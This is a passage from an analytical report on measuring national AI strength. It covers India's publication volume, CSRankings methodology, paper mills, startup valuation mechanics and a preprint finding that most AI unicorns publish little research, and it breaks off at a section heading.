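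The government's ranking of universities, the National Institutional Ranking Framework, adds to the pressure to publish. Research makes up 30% of a university's score, and part of that depends on the number of papers. A high rank attracts fee-paying students, so a private university has a financial reason to publish as much as it can.

Some Indian institutions instead reward publishing in selective venues. According to the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *A report of activities* (2025), the centre doubles a PhD student's scholarship for a paper at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or a similar conference. This is a good incentive, but it reaches very few of the people who write India's AI papers.

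### The defence of Indian output

India does a lot of research for what it spends. Springer Nature's *Global Research Pulse* reports that India spent 0.65% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, compared with more than 2.5% in China. India has 259 researchers per million people. Companies fund 41% of research in India and 77% in China, so Indian universities have fewer rich partners. Kumar and colleagues found that only 0.87% of Indian AI papers had an industry co-author.

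Indian universities also have more than 40 million students to teach and too few doctoral students to share the work. In 2016–17, they awarded 31 master's degrees in engineering for every doctorate, while American universities awarded about six. Only 2.5% of India's higher education institutions run doctoral programmes. The shortage matters most for conference papers, because doctoral students do much of the work behind them.

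Indian researchers also have limited access to computing power. By May 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission had secured more than 34,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. But the Centre for Society and Policy reports that only 62 researchers and academic institutions had gained access by that November. India has over 1,100 universities. The United States had 175 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025 and China had 47, while India has had fewer than ten on recent lists.

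Many of India's best students leave. Chahal and colleagues report that Indians earned about 783 engineering doctorates a year in the United States from 2015 to 2017, equal to 21% of the number India awarded. More than 90% of Indian graduate students in the United States intended to stay, and if they do, their later papers count as American.

All of this answers the claim that Indian researchers are less able, but it doesn't undermine the ranking, because a country needs money, supervisors, computers and people to produce new results. If India lacks them, its research capability is lower, and the conference figures correctly reflect that.

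A different argument is that conferences such as NeurIPS miss good work on local problems. India has hundreds of languages, and its researchers accordingly specialise in speech recognition, which made up 5% of Indian AI papers in 2010–19 but 2% of the world's. Indian researchers wrote about 9% of all papers on the subject. Speech researchers have their own conferences, chiefly Interspeech and ICASSP, which rankings of AI research often ignore. A system that understands a farmer speaking Bhojpuri may be worth more to India than a slightly better general method, but NeurIPS reviewers might find it too narrow.

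It is hard to say how much good work is missed this way. Some work on local subjects does reach leading conferences, such as a paper at ACL 2025, listed by the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre, that tests language models for bias and stereotypes in Indian settings. Speech also makes up only about 5% of India's AI output, while pattern recognition and computer vision, which have leading conferences open to anyone, make up 38%. Research on local problems could therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 7.6% and 1.4%.

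Springer Nature makes a more direct case for the quality of India's research. India had 19,000 papers from 2023 among the most cited 10% in their fields, the third-highest number in the world, and its average field-normalised score rose from 0.73 in 2015 to 0.89 in 2024. Those 19,000 were 11% of India's papers, above the world average of 10% but below the other nine countries in the same table, which range from 12% to 18%. Kumar and colleagues, using Web of Science, put India's share lower, at 7.85% for 2014 to 2023. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest, since India is the second-largest source of submissions to its journals. Still, India's average score did improve, and it did so while output was growing rapidly, when one might expect quality to fall.

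### Volume and selectivity in China

China shows that a country can increase both research output and research strength at once. The South China Morning Post reported that Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities took the first four places in the world at ICLR 2026. These universities also publish very many ordinary papers.

China produced 23.2% of AI publications in 2023 and India 9.2%, according to Stanford HAI figures reported in *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025). In the Change Engine figures for 2018 to 2023, China's share of selective conference papers was 22.8%, about the same as its share of all AI papers in the Stanford figures. India's share of selective conference papers was less than a sixth of its share of all AI papers. China also did better than India in journals across the sciences, with 62% of its papers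 in top-quartile journals in 2024, compared with 51% of American papers and 30% of Indian ones.

Chinese universities also used to pursue volume, and many paid cash for papers in indexed journals. The government told them to stop in 2020. In computer science, universities also had a better target, a graded list of conferences and journals published by the China Computer Federation. NeurIPS and ICML are in its top class, and many departments use the list to judge staff and students. Ambitious researchers in China therefore had a reason to aim for top conferences, while those in India had a reason to aim for journals. Funding probably mattered more than the list, since China spends about four times as large a share of its GDP on research as India does.

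### How CSRankings works

CSRankings, a website started by the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks computer science departments only by their papers at a few selective conferences. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strains of the conference system, lists those for AI: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning; CVPR, ECCV and ICCV for vision; ACL, EMNLP and NAACL for language processing; AAAI and IJCAI for general AI; and SIGIR and WWW for web and information retrieval. CSRankings doesn't count journals or the speech conferences Interspeech and ICASSP, so India's speech researchers get no credit for papers at their main conferences.

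The calculation has three steps.

1. Each paper is worth one credit, divided equally among its authors. On a paper with five authors, each has 0.2.
2. A department receives the credits of its faculty members, meaning permanent academics who can supervise doctoral students. Shares belonging to students, postdocs and people in companies go to nobody.
3. The site combines a department's credits in the chosen areas with a geometric mean, after adding one to each so that a zero does not wipe out the score.

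For *n* areas with credits *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the formula is:

score = [(*a*₁ + 1) × (*a*₂ + 1) × … × (*aₙ* + 1)]^(1/*n*)

The mean strongly favours breadth. A department with 30 credits in machine learning and none in the other four AI areas scores the fifth root of 31, about 2. A department with four credits in each of the five areas scores 5, so it ranks far higher despite having a third fewer credits.

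CSRankings does not divide by the number of staff, so large departments do better. It also credits all of a professor's past papers to their current employer. If an IIT professor moves to Texas, credit for the work done in India moves too, and both departments' rankings change without any new papers. This makes sense for the site's purpose, which is to help students choose a supervisor, but it makes the rankings less useful for measuring what a country has produced.

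A university with 2,000 AI papers in unselective journals and none at the listed conferences would rank near the top of its country by total output, as several private universities do in Cavaglioni's list. CSRankings would give it the lowest possible score. India's national ranking would give it credit for the papers, but it also scores teaching, graduates' results and reputation. Academics' opinions make up 30% of the score in the QS World University Rankings, so the university's position there would depend heavily on whether foreign professors had heard of it. The Shanghai ranking gives 20% of its score to papers in indexed journals and another 20% to staff on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers.

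CSRankings comes closest to measuring the kind of research this university is not doing. But a score of zero understates the university's work, because some of its 2,000 papers are probably useful and writing them trained people. The Centre for Society and Policy thinks research at private universities helps explain why India has so many graduates with AI skills. The number of papers is a rough measure of this benefit to industry, but it is not evidence of new and important results.

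### How output can be inflated

Paper mills are businesses that write fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. In 2023, publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers, a record at the time, and over 8,000 of them came from Hindawi, a publisher Wiley had bought in 2021. Many had appeared in special issues, for which guest editors choose the papers. Wiley closed four of the worst-affected journals, including *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, whose papers many databases would classify as AI.

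Springer Nature reports that publishers have retracted between 0.1% and 0.3% of India's output. For the 195,000 articles that Indian researchers published in 2024, that would be roughly 200 to 600 papers, too few to change the national total much. But the retraction rate includes only the bad papers that somebody noticed and a journal agreed to withdraw, so the number of bad papers must be higher. Under an announced change, India's national ranking will penalise universities with many retractions. This is an improvement, but it also gives universities a reason not to report problems in their own papers.

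Citation rings are groups of authors or journals that agree to cite each other, and a university can do something similar by having its staff cite each other's papers. In 2023, the journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch reported that undergraduates at Saveetha's dental college wrote research manuscripts in a timed exam, and that the resulting papers often cited other work from the college. The case concerned dentistry, but Saveetha is also one of the institutions behind India's volume of AI research.

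Such habits may explain an odd result in Kumar and colleagues' data. Private universities publish much less often in top-quartile journals than the IITs and IISc, yet 0.84% of their papers are among the world's most cited 1%, against 0.73% for the premier institutes. Private universities may do excellent work that good journals overlook, or their citations may be inflated. Counting citations from outside each university would help to distinguish between these explanations.

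Paying researchers to list a university as an affiliation is cheaper than paying for research. *Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had offered highly cited foreign researchers about $72,000 a year for part-time posts. In return, they spent a few weeks a year on campus and added the university to their entry on the highly cited list. More than 60 had signed up. The payments made sense because that list counts heavily in the Shanghai ranking. In 2023, the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended the chemist Rafael Luque without pay for 13 years over his posts abroad, including one at King Saud University in Riyadh. Clarivate left more than 1,000 candidates off its 2023 highly cited list because of suspected misconduct.

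A second affiliation also changes the national totals. Under whole counting, if a chemist in Córdoba writes a paper alone and lists a Saudi university as a second address, Spain and Saudi Arabia each get one full credit. Saudi Arabia is India's second most frequent partner in AI, with 608 joint papers in Kumar and colleagues' data, compared with 684 for the United States, which has a far larger research system. Many Indian academics hold ordinary jobs in Saudi Arabia, so the figure is not evidence of payments. But affiliation data don't show whether an address reflects a real collaboration or was bought, so rankings that use whole counting give both the same credit.

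## What does the valuation of an AI startup measure?

Universities can inflate their paper counts cheaply. Startup valuations look like firmer evidence, because somebody has paid real money. But investors usually buy only a small part of a company, and the valuation is a calculation based on what they paid:

valuation = money invested ÷ share of the company bought

If investors pay $2 billion for 5% of a company, they value the whole company at $40 billion. That includes the $2 billion the company has just received, so they value the existing business at $38 billion.

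### Why the headline figure is usually too high

The calculation treats every share as equal to the ones just sold. But investors in startups buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack, commonly including the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company. Suppose the $40 billion company later sells for $10 billion. The investors' 5 per cent stake would be worth $500 million, but they can take back the whole $2 billion they invested. They paid partly for this protection, so an ordinary share was always worth less than one of theirs.

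Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, used legal filings to work out what each class of shares was worth at 135 American unicorns. Reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were reported at more than double their fair value. At the average overstatement, a company reported at $40 billion would be worth about $27 billion, and one reported at $1.4 billion would fall below the $1 billion threshold for a unicorn. These companies predate the current boom and terms differ between deals, so dividing a current AI startup's valuation by 1.48 would not reliably give its fair value, but reported valuations are probably still too high.

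Some AI startups now sell shares at two prices in what is essentially the same funding round. Temkin, in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, describes a round by Aaru, which simulates customers for market research. The venture capital firm Redpoint invested a large part of its money at a valuation of $450 million and a smaller part at $1 billion, which let Aaru call itself a unicorn. If Redpoint had invested $90 million at the lower valuation and $10 million at the higher one, it would have bought 21% of the company for $100 million, at an average valuation of about $476 million.

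Nobody knows how common these dual-valuation deals are. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* quotes one investor's estimate of 25% of recent deals, and six others gave similar accounts, but a partner at the venture firm Sequoia called the practice rare. Carta, a company that keeps share records for startups, found 20 such deals in six to twelve months, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*. Even a few dozen affect counts of unicorns by country, because the lower price can be far below the $1 billion threshold. Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced a valuation of $1.1 billion days after its lead investor had bought in at a valuation of $250 million.

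### Expected profit and the supply of capital

Investors in young companies expect most of them to fail and hope that a few will succeed enormously. Many early-stage funds aim for ten times their money. If a fund thinks a laboratory has a one in ten chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, the laboratory's expected value is $100 billion. A fund that wants a tenfold return would therefore value it at $10 billion today.

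Good research can raise a startup's chance of success, but so can a strong sales team or a weak competitor. The return investors require matters as much as the chance of success, and it depends on how much money they have to invest. If funds accepted eight times their money, the same laboratory would be worth $12.5 billion without having done anything new.

Large funds pay more to win deals. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Kyle Stanford of PitchBook says that funds with $5 billion to invest will add 15% or 20% to a valuation to secure a deal. The column attributes the shrinking size of new unicorns mainly to funds' eagerness to invest early. AI companies that became unicorns in early 2026 had 189 employees on average, compared with 531 at other new unicorns, and half of the AI companies were little more than three years old.

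### Twelve laboratories with nothing on sale

In the most extreme cases, investors value companies that don't yet have a product. In May 2026 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, listed twelve such companies in GeekWire. They had raised more than $29 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. None had a product on general sale, although two had released limited research tools. More than half of the combined valuation came from Project Prometheus, co-founded by Jeff Bezos, at $38 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion. Safe Superintelligence had 16 employees when investors agreed to that valuation, or $2 billion per employee.

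If the valuations include the money raised, as announced figures usually do, investors valued the companies' people and plans alone at nearly $100 billion. Etzioni's explanation is that "investors are pricing CVs, not products". About four fifths of the founders have doctorates, and former DeepMind researchers lead four of the twelve companies.

He compares them with biotechnology firms. Roughly 80% of the biotechnology companies that went public in 2021 had no revenue, and fewer than one in ten drugs not yet in human trials ever reach the market. Even so, a Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology listings from 1997 to 2016 found that they created over $100 billion for shareholders, although more than half of the companies failed.

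But biotechnology investors release money in stages, as a drug passes scientific tests, whereas AI investors have mostly paid in one large round at the start. A drug company's valuation therefore contains some information about results, since it rises partly because an experiment worked. A new AI laboratory has no results yet, so its valuation contains almost no such information. Etzioni expects disappointment and points to companies that raised billions on their founders' fame, such as the augmented-reality headset maker Magic Leap and the video service Quibi.

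The case for the investors rests mainly on OpenAI. It spent seven years without a consumer product, then released ChatGPT and went from no revenue to more than $10 billion in three years. Etzioni calculates that investors who want ten times $127 billion would get it if one of the twelve laboratories became worth about $1.3 trillion, even if the other eleven failed. Anthropic, which also had no product in 2022, has since passed that figure.

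Investors may also know things about talent that paper counts miss. Leading companies publish little, so a researcher's most important work may be known only to former colleagues, whom investors can ask. Inflection AI, another of Etzioni's warnings, lends some support to this view, since Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology even though the startup had no successful product.

But investors show little sign of examining the research closely. One investor who heard a pitch from Thinking Machines Lab, valued at $12 billion, called it "the most absurd pitch meeting" because the founder, Mira Murati, could not answer questions about what the company was building. Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve laboratories and probably understands the technology better than most investors, but it also sells them chips, so it can profit even from a laboratory that fails. The valuations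 probably do reflect talent, but much of what they reflect is work the founders did elsewhere, which the citation counts have already credited to another institution and sometimes to another country.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026. At the end of the first day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Scaling that figure in proportion to the share price gives the company's value on later dates.

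| | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) gives the opening price, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives the price on 24 November. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares stood 45% above the offer price, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

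Anthropic's value fell by about a quarter in five days and then rose by nearly half in ten. The rise alone, about $700 billion, was more than five times the combined valuation of Etzioni's twelve laboratories. A laboratory's ability to do research does not change that fast. Part of the fall came from a wider sell-off of technology shares. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that the sell-off had begun earlier and that Nvidia lost about 14% in it the day after the listing. Analysts also disagreed about the right price. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one called the fall "the real price discovery" while three brokerages stayed positive.

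Valuations of private companies look steadier only because investors don't set a new price until the company sells more shares, which may happen once a year or less. In April 2026, Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation was a year old. A national total of startup valuations therefore combines prices from different months, and some of them would be very different if set today.

A startup's valuation sometimes falls for a reason connected with its research. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Its annualized revenue has been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, partly because customers disliked its latest model, GPT-6.2. The stalled revenue shows investors only how well the model sells.

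### Do patents, papers or doctorates raise funding?

If investors pay for research, startups with more of it should raise more money. Zhu and Motohashi (2024) tested part of this idea on 396 American AI startups founded between 2010 and 2017 in *The Fundraising of AI Startups*, a study for the Japanese research institute RIETI. They took funding histories from Crunchbase and used archived copies of each startup's website to see whether the startup had a prototype, how technical the site's language was and how often the site mentioned universities. They estimated how each feature related to the money raised in the Series A, usually the first large funding round, holding the other features constant.

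| Feature | Difference in money raised |
|---|---|
| One more patent filed before the round | +6.5% |
| Twice as much money raised earlier | +20% |
| One more investor in the round | +4% |
| More mentions of universities | no clear effect |
| A prototype | no clear effect |

The patent effect is small but fairly solid, with a margin of error from about 3% to 10%. A startup would need three extra patents to match the effect of having previously raised twice as much money, and the average startup had filed only 0.6. Prototypes brought the round forward by about four and a half months. The "valuation" in the study is the amount raised, not what the companies were worth. The study covers only startups that obtained a Series A, so it cannot show whether patents help a company get funded in the first place.

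Zhu and Motohashi did not test publications or doctorates, and the evidence on those is thinner and less direct. In *When Do Ventures Founded by Research-oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform?*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared 2,770 startups that had a published researcher among their founders with startups that had none, matched by country, industry, founding year and year of first investment. When the founder had published in the startup's own field, the company was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be sold or listed, against an average of 26%. When the founder had published only in other fields, the company did worse than its match. The study covers all industries and measures how companies ended up, not what investors paid. Hong and colleagues also cite a study of biomedical startups in which academic founders raised about as much money as other founders but then did worse.

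*The effect of Artificial Intelligence experts on Venture Capital funding* (Kokkelkorn, 2023), a self-described exploratory master's thesis on 412 young companies, found that the education of a startup's AI expert had a positive effect on the amount the startup raised. *Founder Backgrounds and Startup Funding* (Adl, 2025) studied 2,113 companies in all industries from the startup programme Y Combinator and found that founders' backgrounds explained less than 4% of the differences in funding. Each additional co-founder was associated with about 21% more funding, but Zhu and Motohashi found no such effect among AI startups. Adl's data did not identify founders with doctorates. They also covered only companies that Y Combinator had chosen from many applicants, which may hide the effect of credentials on getting in.

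University research seems to help startups in the same city. *Exploring the Regional Spillover Effects of University AI Research* compared American metropolitan areas, using CSRankings data for 14 AI conferences, and found that places whose universities published more had more startups with better venture funding. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because places such as the San Francisco area have both strong universities and many investors. Gofman and Jin (2021) came closer to testing cause by studying universities that lost AI professors. They concluded that specialised AI teaching helps students found AI startups and attract venture money. A country's university research may therefore raise its startup funding years later, through the people it trained.

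### Which companies count as AI startups?

The label "AI startup" is easy to get. In *The State of AI* (2019), the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies classed as AI startups and found no evidence of AI in the products of about 40%. In many cases, the label came from an outside website. The companies had little reason to object, because startups described as AI raised between 15% and 50% more in a funding round than other software companies.

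Today a startup can add a chatbot built on another company's model in an afternoon, so fewer companies would fail MMC's test, but passing it would mean less. The newer problem is that definitions are too broad. PitchBook listed 372 AI unicorns in March 2025, including the payments company Stripe, the games company Epic Games and the design tool Canva (Garfinkle, 2025, *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook*). Together, those three were worth $127.5 billion, as much as all twelve of Etzioni's laboratories a year later. One investor defended the broad list by arguing that AI will eventually reach every market. That is a reasonable way to look for investments, but it would turn a ranking of AI companies into a ranking of technology companies. Another investor estimated that 60% to 70% of the AI unicorns receiving funding apply AI to a particular industry, such as health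 care or defence.

Automatic classification is no stricter. *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (2026) searched the descriptions of 2,850 startups in a public dataset for AI keywords and classed 40.6% as AI companies. The dataset is weak evidence about startups in general, but it shows the method's limits, since keywords reflect how a company describes itself rather than what it has built.

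### Where a company is registered

Analysts also have to assign each startup to a country, as they do with papers. A company can be registered in one country, have its headquarters in another and employ its researchers in a third. Founders often register a parent company abroad, for tax reasons or because investors prefer laws they know. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the highest valuation on PitchBook's 2025 list, at $220 billion. Its headquarters are in Beijing, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so a ranking by registration would credit the whole valuation to the Cayman Islands.

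Most databases avoid that result by using headquarters, but headquarters can move too. Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and its valuation moved with it. Many Indian founders set up a parent company in Delaware or Singapore, and some move their head office to California to be near customers. If such a company keeps its researchers in Bengaluru, its papers count for India, but its valuation may count for the United States.

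A successful company can also drop out of the count by going public, because a unicorn is by definition private. Anthropic, fifth on the 2025 list, stopped being a unicorn on the day its shares began trading, when the stock market valued it at $1.75 trillion. A ranking by unicorns would show American AI losing one of its most valuable companies that day.

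## Do highly valued AI startups publish research?

Most highly valued AI startups publish little or no research. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of scientific research, and his colleagues counted the papers of AI unicorns in a July 2026 preprint. More than half of the companies had never led a paper.

### 317 companies and 2,077 papers

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint by Ioannidis and colleagues, covers the 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. According to China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), the team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. Other accounts say first or last author.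 The corresponding author, who answers questions about a paper, is often the senior researcher listed last, so the two versions should give similar results.

The search found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints, from at most 158 companies. Citations were even more concentrated, with the top 5% of companies (about 16) receiving over 90% of them and OpenAI alone nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, few people regularly lead papers. Eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more publications that met the rule.

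The unicorns produced about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. That would be 60 papers if the world's 2025 total were near Hook's figure for 2024, or 260 if it were near Stanford HAI's. Tsinghua University alone had 174 first-author papers at ICLR 2026.

OpenAI ranks first by citations in the preprint, followed by Megvii, Hugging Face, Waymo, Momenta, Preferred Networks, Anthropic, Owkin, Databricks and Aibee. Five of the ten are American, and Megvii, Momenta and Aibee are Chinese. Preferred Networks is Japanese, and Owkin is French and American. A list this short is weak evidence about national research, because a single paper can put a company on it. Momenta, which makes self-driving software, is probably there mainly because of one 2018 paper on image recognition. Hugging Face and Preferred Networks have published papers about software that thousands of researchers use and therefore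 cite.

### What the count leaves out

PitchBook listed 372 AI unicorns in March 2025, more than the 317 the preprint found over 27 years, so Ioannidis and colleagues must have used a narrower definition. Even so, some of their companies may have no research to publish. According to Garfinkle, the 15 most valuable companies on PitchBook's list include CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Ramp, which issues company credit cards. A company like Ramp could use AI very well without ever producing a result suitable for NeurIPS.

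The study also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because they are publicly traded, so its result doesn't describe company research as a whole. The gap is serious, since Google contributed to seven of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 on Stanford HAI's list, and Microsoft to five. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) is also incomplete, because it covers only listed companies and so leaves out OpenAI.

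The authorship rule excludes papers on which company researchers appear only in the middle of the author list. For example, it excludes a paper led by a professor and a student even if a startup supplied the data and computers. Some of the excluded papers are important. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* cites earlier work in which the most influential research came from universities and companies working together. The rule also works poorly for company reports that list authors alphabetically or name the company as the author.

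The figure for OpenAI's staff understates how much its researchers publish, for a related reason. The rule credits only one or two people per paper, and the 4,500 employees include salespeople and lawyers. A researcher who leads one paper a year needs five years to qualify, and most of OpenAI's employees joined less than five years ago.

A search by company name also works only if the database recorded the authors' institutions, and 39% of the 2024 publications in Stanford HAI's data have no known affiliation. The search can miss papers if a company has changed its name, and it can include other people's papers if the name is also an ordinary word or surname.

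Correcting these errors would raise the counts, but it probably wouldn't show that most unicorns are research organisations. CSET applied a looser rule to 55 early-stage startups in its database of companies active in AI, counting any AI paper with an author from the company. Only 19 (35%) had such a paper. These startups are smaller and younger than unicorns, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the strict authorship rule is not the main reason so many companies have no papers counted.

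The omission of blog posts and technical reports matters more, because that is where the leading companies now describe their work.

### Why companies gain little from papers

Three researchers who commented on the preprint for the press were not surprised by its findings. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry. A drug company can publish a finding and still profit from it, because a patent stops competitors from selling the same molecule. But an AI company that discloses a technical advance often gets little in return.

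Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gave the best-known example of a company's published research helping a competitor. In 2017, Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google patented parts of the design, but Abdalla said nobody pays Google for it. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT and became one of Google's main competitors.

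Patents complicate Ahmed's argument a little, because a patent also discloses an invention. *AI Patents in the United States and China* found that in both countries, the stock market values listed companies more highly if they hold AI patents. Zhu and Motohashi found a smaller advantage for startups raising money. But investors may be paying for legal protection, which papers don't offer, or for companies that are good at AI in other ways, so Ahmed's argument still holds for papers.

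Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, objected to the measure itself. Peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for a startup, so many companies announce new models in blog posts and technical reports and release code or data alongside them. The preprint did not track any of this. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results and build on them. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

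Hugging Face has a commercial interest in sharing, but the criterion is good. A blog post released with working model weights is easier to verify than a peer-reviewed paper released without code or weights. But no database catalogues blog posts by country, and nobody outside the company reviews them before publication.

### Secrecy at the leading companies

Many of the strongest models fail Ghosh's test. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020, these two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their most resource-intensive models, including the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training data and the length of training.

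When companies don't disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates it from their hardware or the model's test results. By these estimates, American models use more than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says the comparison can't be fully substantiated for recent years because American companies haven't reported their own figures.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after people start using a model. They were more willing to publish tests of what their models can do, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce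 the results.

Companies' share of the most cited papers has fallen over the same period. Stanford HAI counts 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 and six among those of 2024. The six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google was an author on seven of the 2024 papers. The drop is nearly three times the standard deviation of the change between two such lists, so it is unlikely to be chance. Companies may have started writing more of their best papers with universities, which would lower the count without any new secrecy. But Parisot and Zavrel also saw Google and OpenAI publishing less, and the rest of the evidence on disclosure also suggests that companies are becoming more secretive.

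In those same years, companies built almost all of the notable models. Their papers became less prominent as their systems improved, so the prominence of papers did not track capability.

### Theranos and the health-care unicorns

Ioannidis became interested in unicorns because of Theranos, a startup that said it could run hundreds of blood tests on a tiny drop of blood. Ioannidis (2015) pointed out in *Stealth research* that Theranos had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* but not in the biomedical literature. On 5 January 2015, a search of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, found only two unrelated articles by its employees. Investors valued the company at $9 billion. According to The Stanford Daily, its lawyers tried to persuade Ioannidis to withdraw or soften the criticism, saying that Theranos was winning approval from the American drug regulator.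 That October the journalist John Carreyrou exposed the technology as faulty, and Theranos closed in 2018.

Ioannidis then asked whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019, he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan published a study of 47 health-care companies that were or had been unicorns. Muoio explains in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that they took the companies from the CB Insights database, searched PubMed for papers and counted citations in Web of Science. They classed a paper as highly cited if it had at least 50 citations.

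| | Still private | Sold or listed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 | 47 |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |

The last row comes from Healthcare Dive, which also reports that two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, wrote 196 of the 425 papers. Publishing among health-care unicorns was therefore concentrated in a few companies, as Ioannidis later found in AI.

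More valuable companies did not publish more. Telecare Aware's *Where's the evidence?* quotes the study as finding a slightly negative relationship between valuation and papers that was not statistically significant. Intarcia, the most valuable company still private, at $5.5 billion, had six papers on its main product, none of them highly cited. *Voice is the New Blood*, an article on startups that diagnose illness from people's voices, goes further and says that publishing has no effect on valuation, but the 2019 data can't support that. With 47 companies, a correlation must be about 0.3 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. Every company in the sample was also worth over $1 billion at some point, and papers may matter more before a company reaches that valuation.

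Cristea and colleagues also gave examples of expensive failures. The drug company AbbVie paid $10.2 billion for Stemcentrx, which had 16 papers, and its main drug later failed in a late-stage trial. AstraZeneca bought Acerta for about $7 billion and later had to admit that Acerta had falsified laboratory data. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because most experimental drugs fail, whatever their makers publish. Acerta also had a highly cited paper, so publishing did not prevent the falsification.

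Investors objected that papers are only one check on a biomedical company. Nina Kjellson of the venture firm Canaan Partners thought asking startups for more papers would be an unnecessary burden. Ioannidis replied that he didn't want startups to become "publication factories", and that one well-documented paper could be enough. In an interview for MedCity News' *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019), he accepted that startups have other priorities. But he doubted investors could judge the science, even those with medical degrees or doctorates, because biomedical research is so specialised.

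### Where the comparison with AI fails

Theranos could hide its failure because it controlled the machines. Patients could not easily tell that a result was wrong, and outside scientists could not run the tests. Most AI companies that sell a model can't hide in this way. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model, and others came with downloadable weights. Customers and independent testers can give such a model new problems, and they would find out within days if it could not do what the company claimed.

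Outside testing has limits, though. If a company keeps its training data secret, testers can't be sure whether the data included their questions. Testing also can't reveal how much energy training used. Researchers who responded to the preprint said that the lack of publications makes effects on energy use and safety harder to assess. Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use.

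The comparison with Theranos therefore holds best for two kinds of AI company. The first is a startup that sells AI for medical use, where a wrong answer can harm a patient before anyone notices a pattern of errors. The second is a laboratory with nothing on sale, like the twelve that Etzioni lists in *The Virgin Unicorns*. Outsiders cannot test its product, so unless it publishes, investors can rely only on its founders' reputations and their own private enquiries.

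### From high valuation to published research

A valuation above $1 billion is poor evidence that a company publishes, since more than half of AI unicorns have never led a paper. The size of the valuation may be better evidence. Four of the ten most valuable AI unicorns on PitchBook's 2025 list (OpenAI, Databricks, Anthropic and Waymo) are also among the ten most cited in the preprint. If valuation and citations were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.3 companies.

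The overlap does not show that investors valued these companies for their papers. Large, well-funded companies can afford research teams, and several of the most cited papers came out years before the valuations. For example, OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made the company famous.

Counting a country's unicorns is nearly useless as a guide to its published research, because OpenAI counts the same as a company that has never published anything. Adding up their valuations works better, because the few most valuable companies make up most of the total, but the total also includes very large companies such as Stripe whose main business isn't AI.

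### From few papers to weak research

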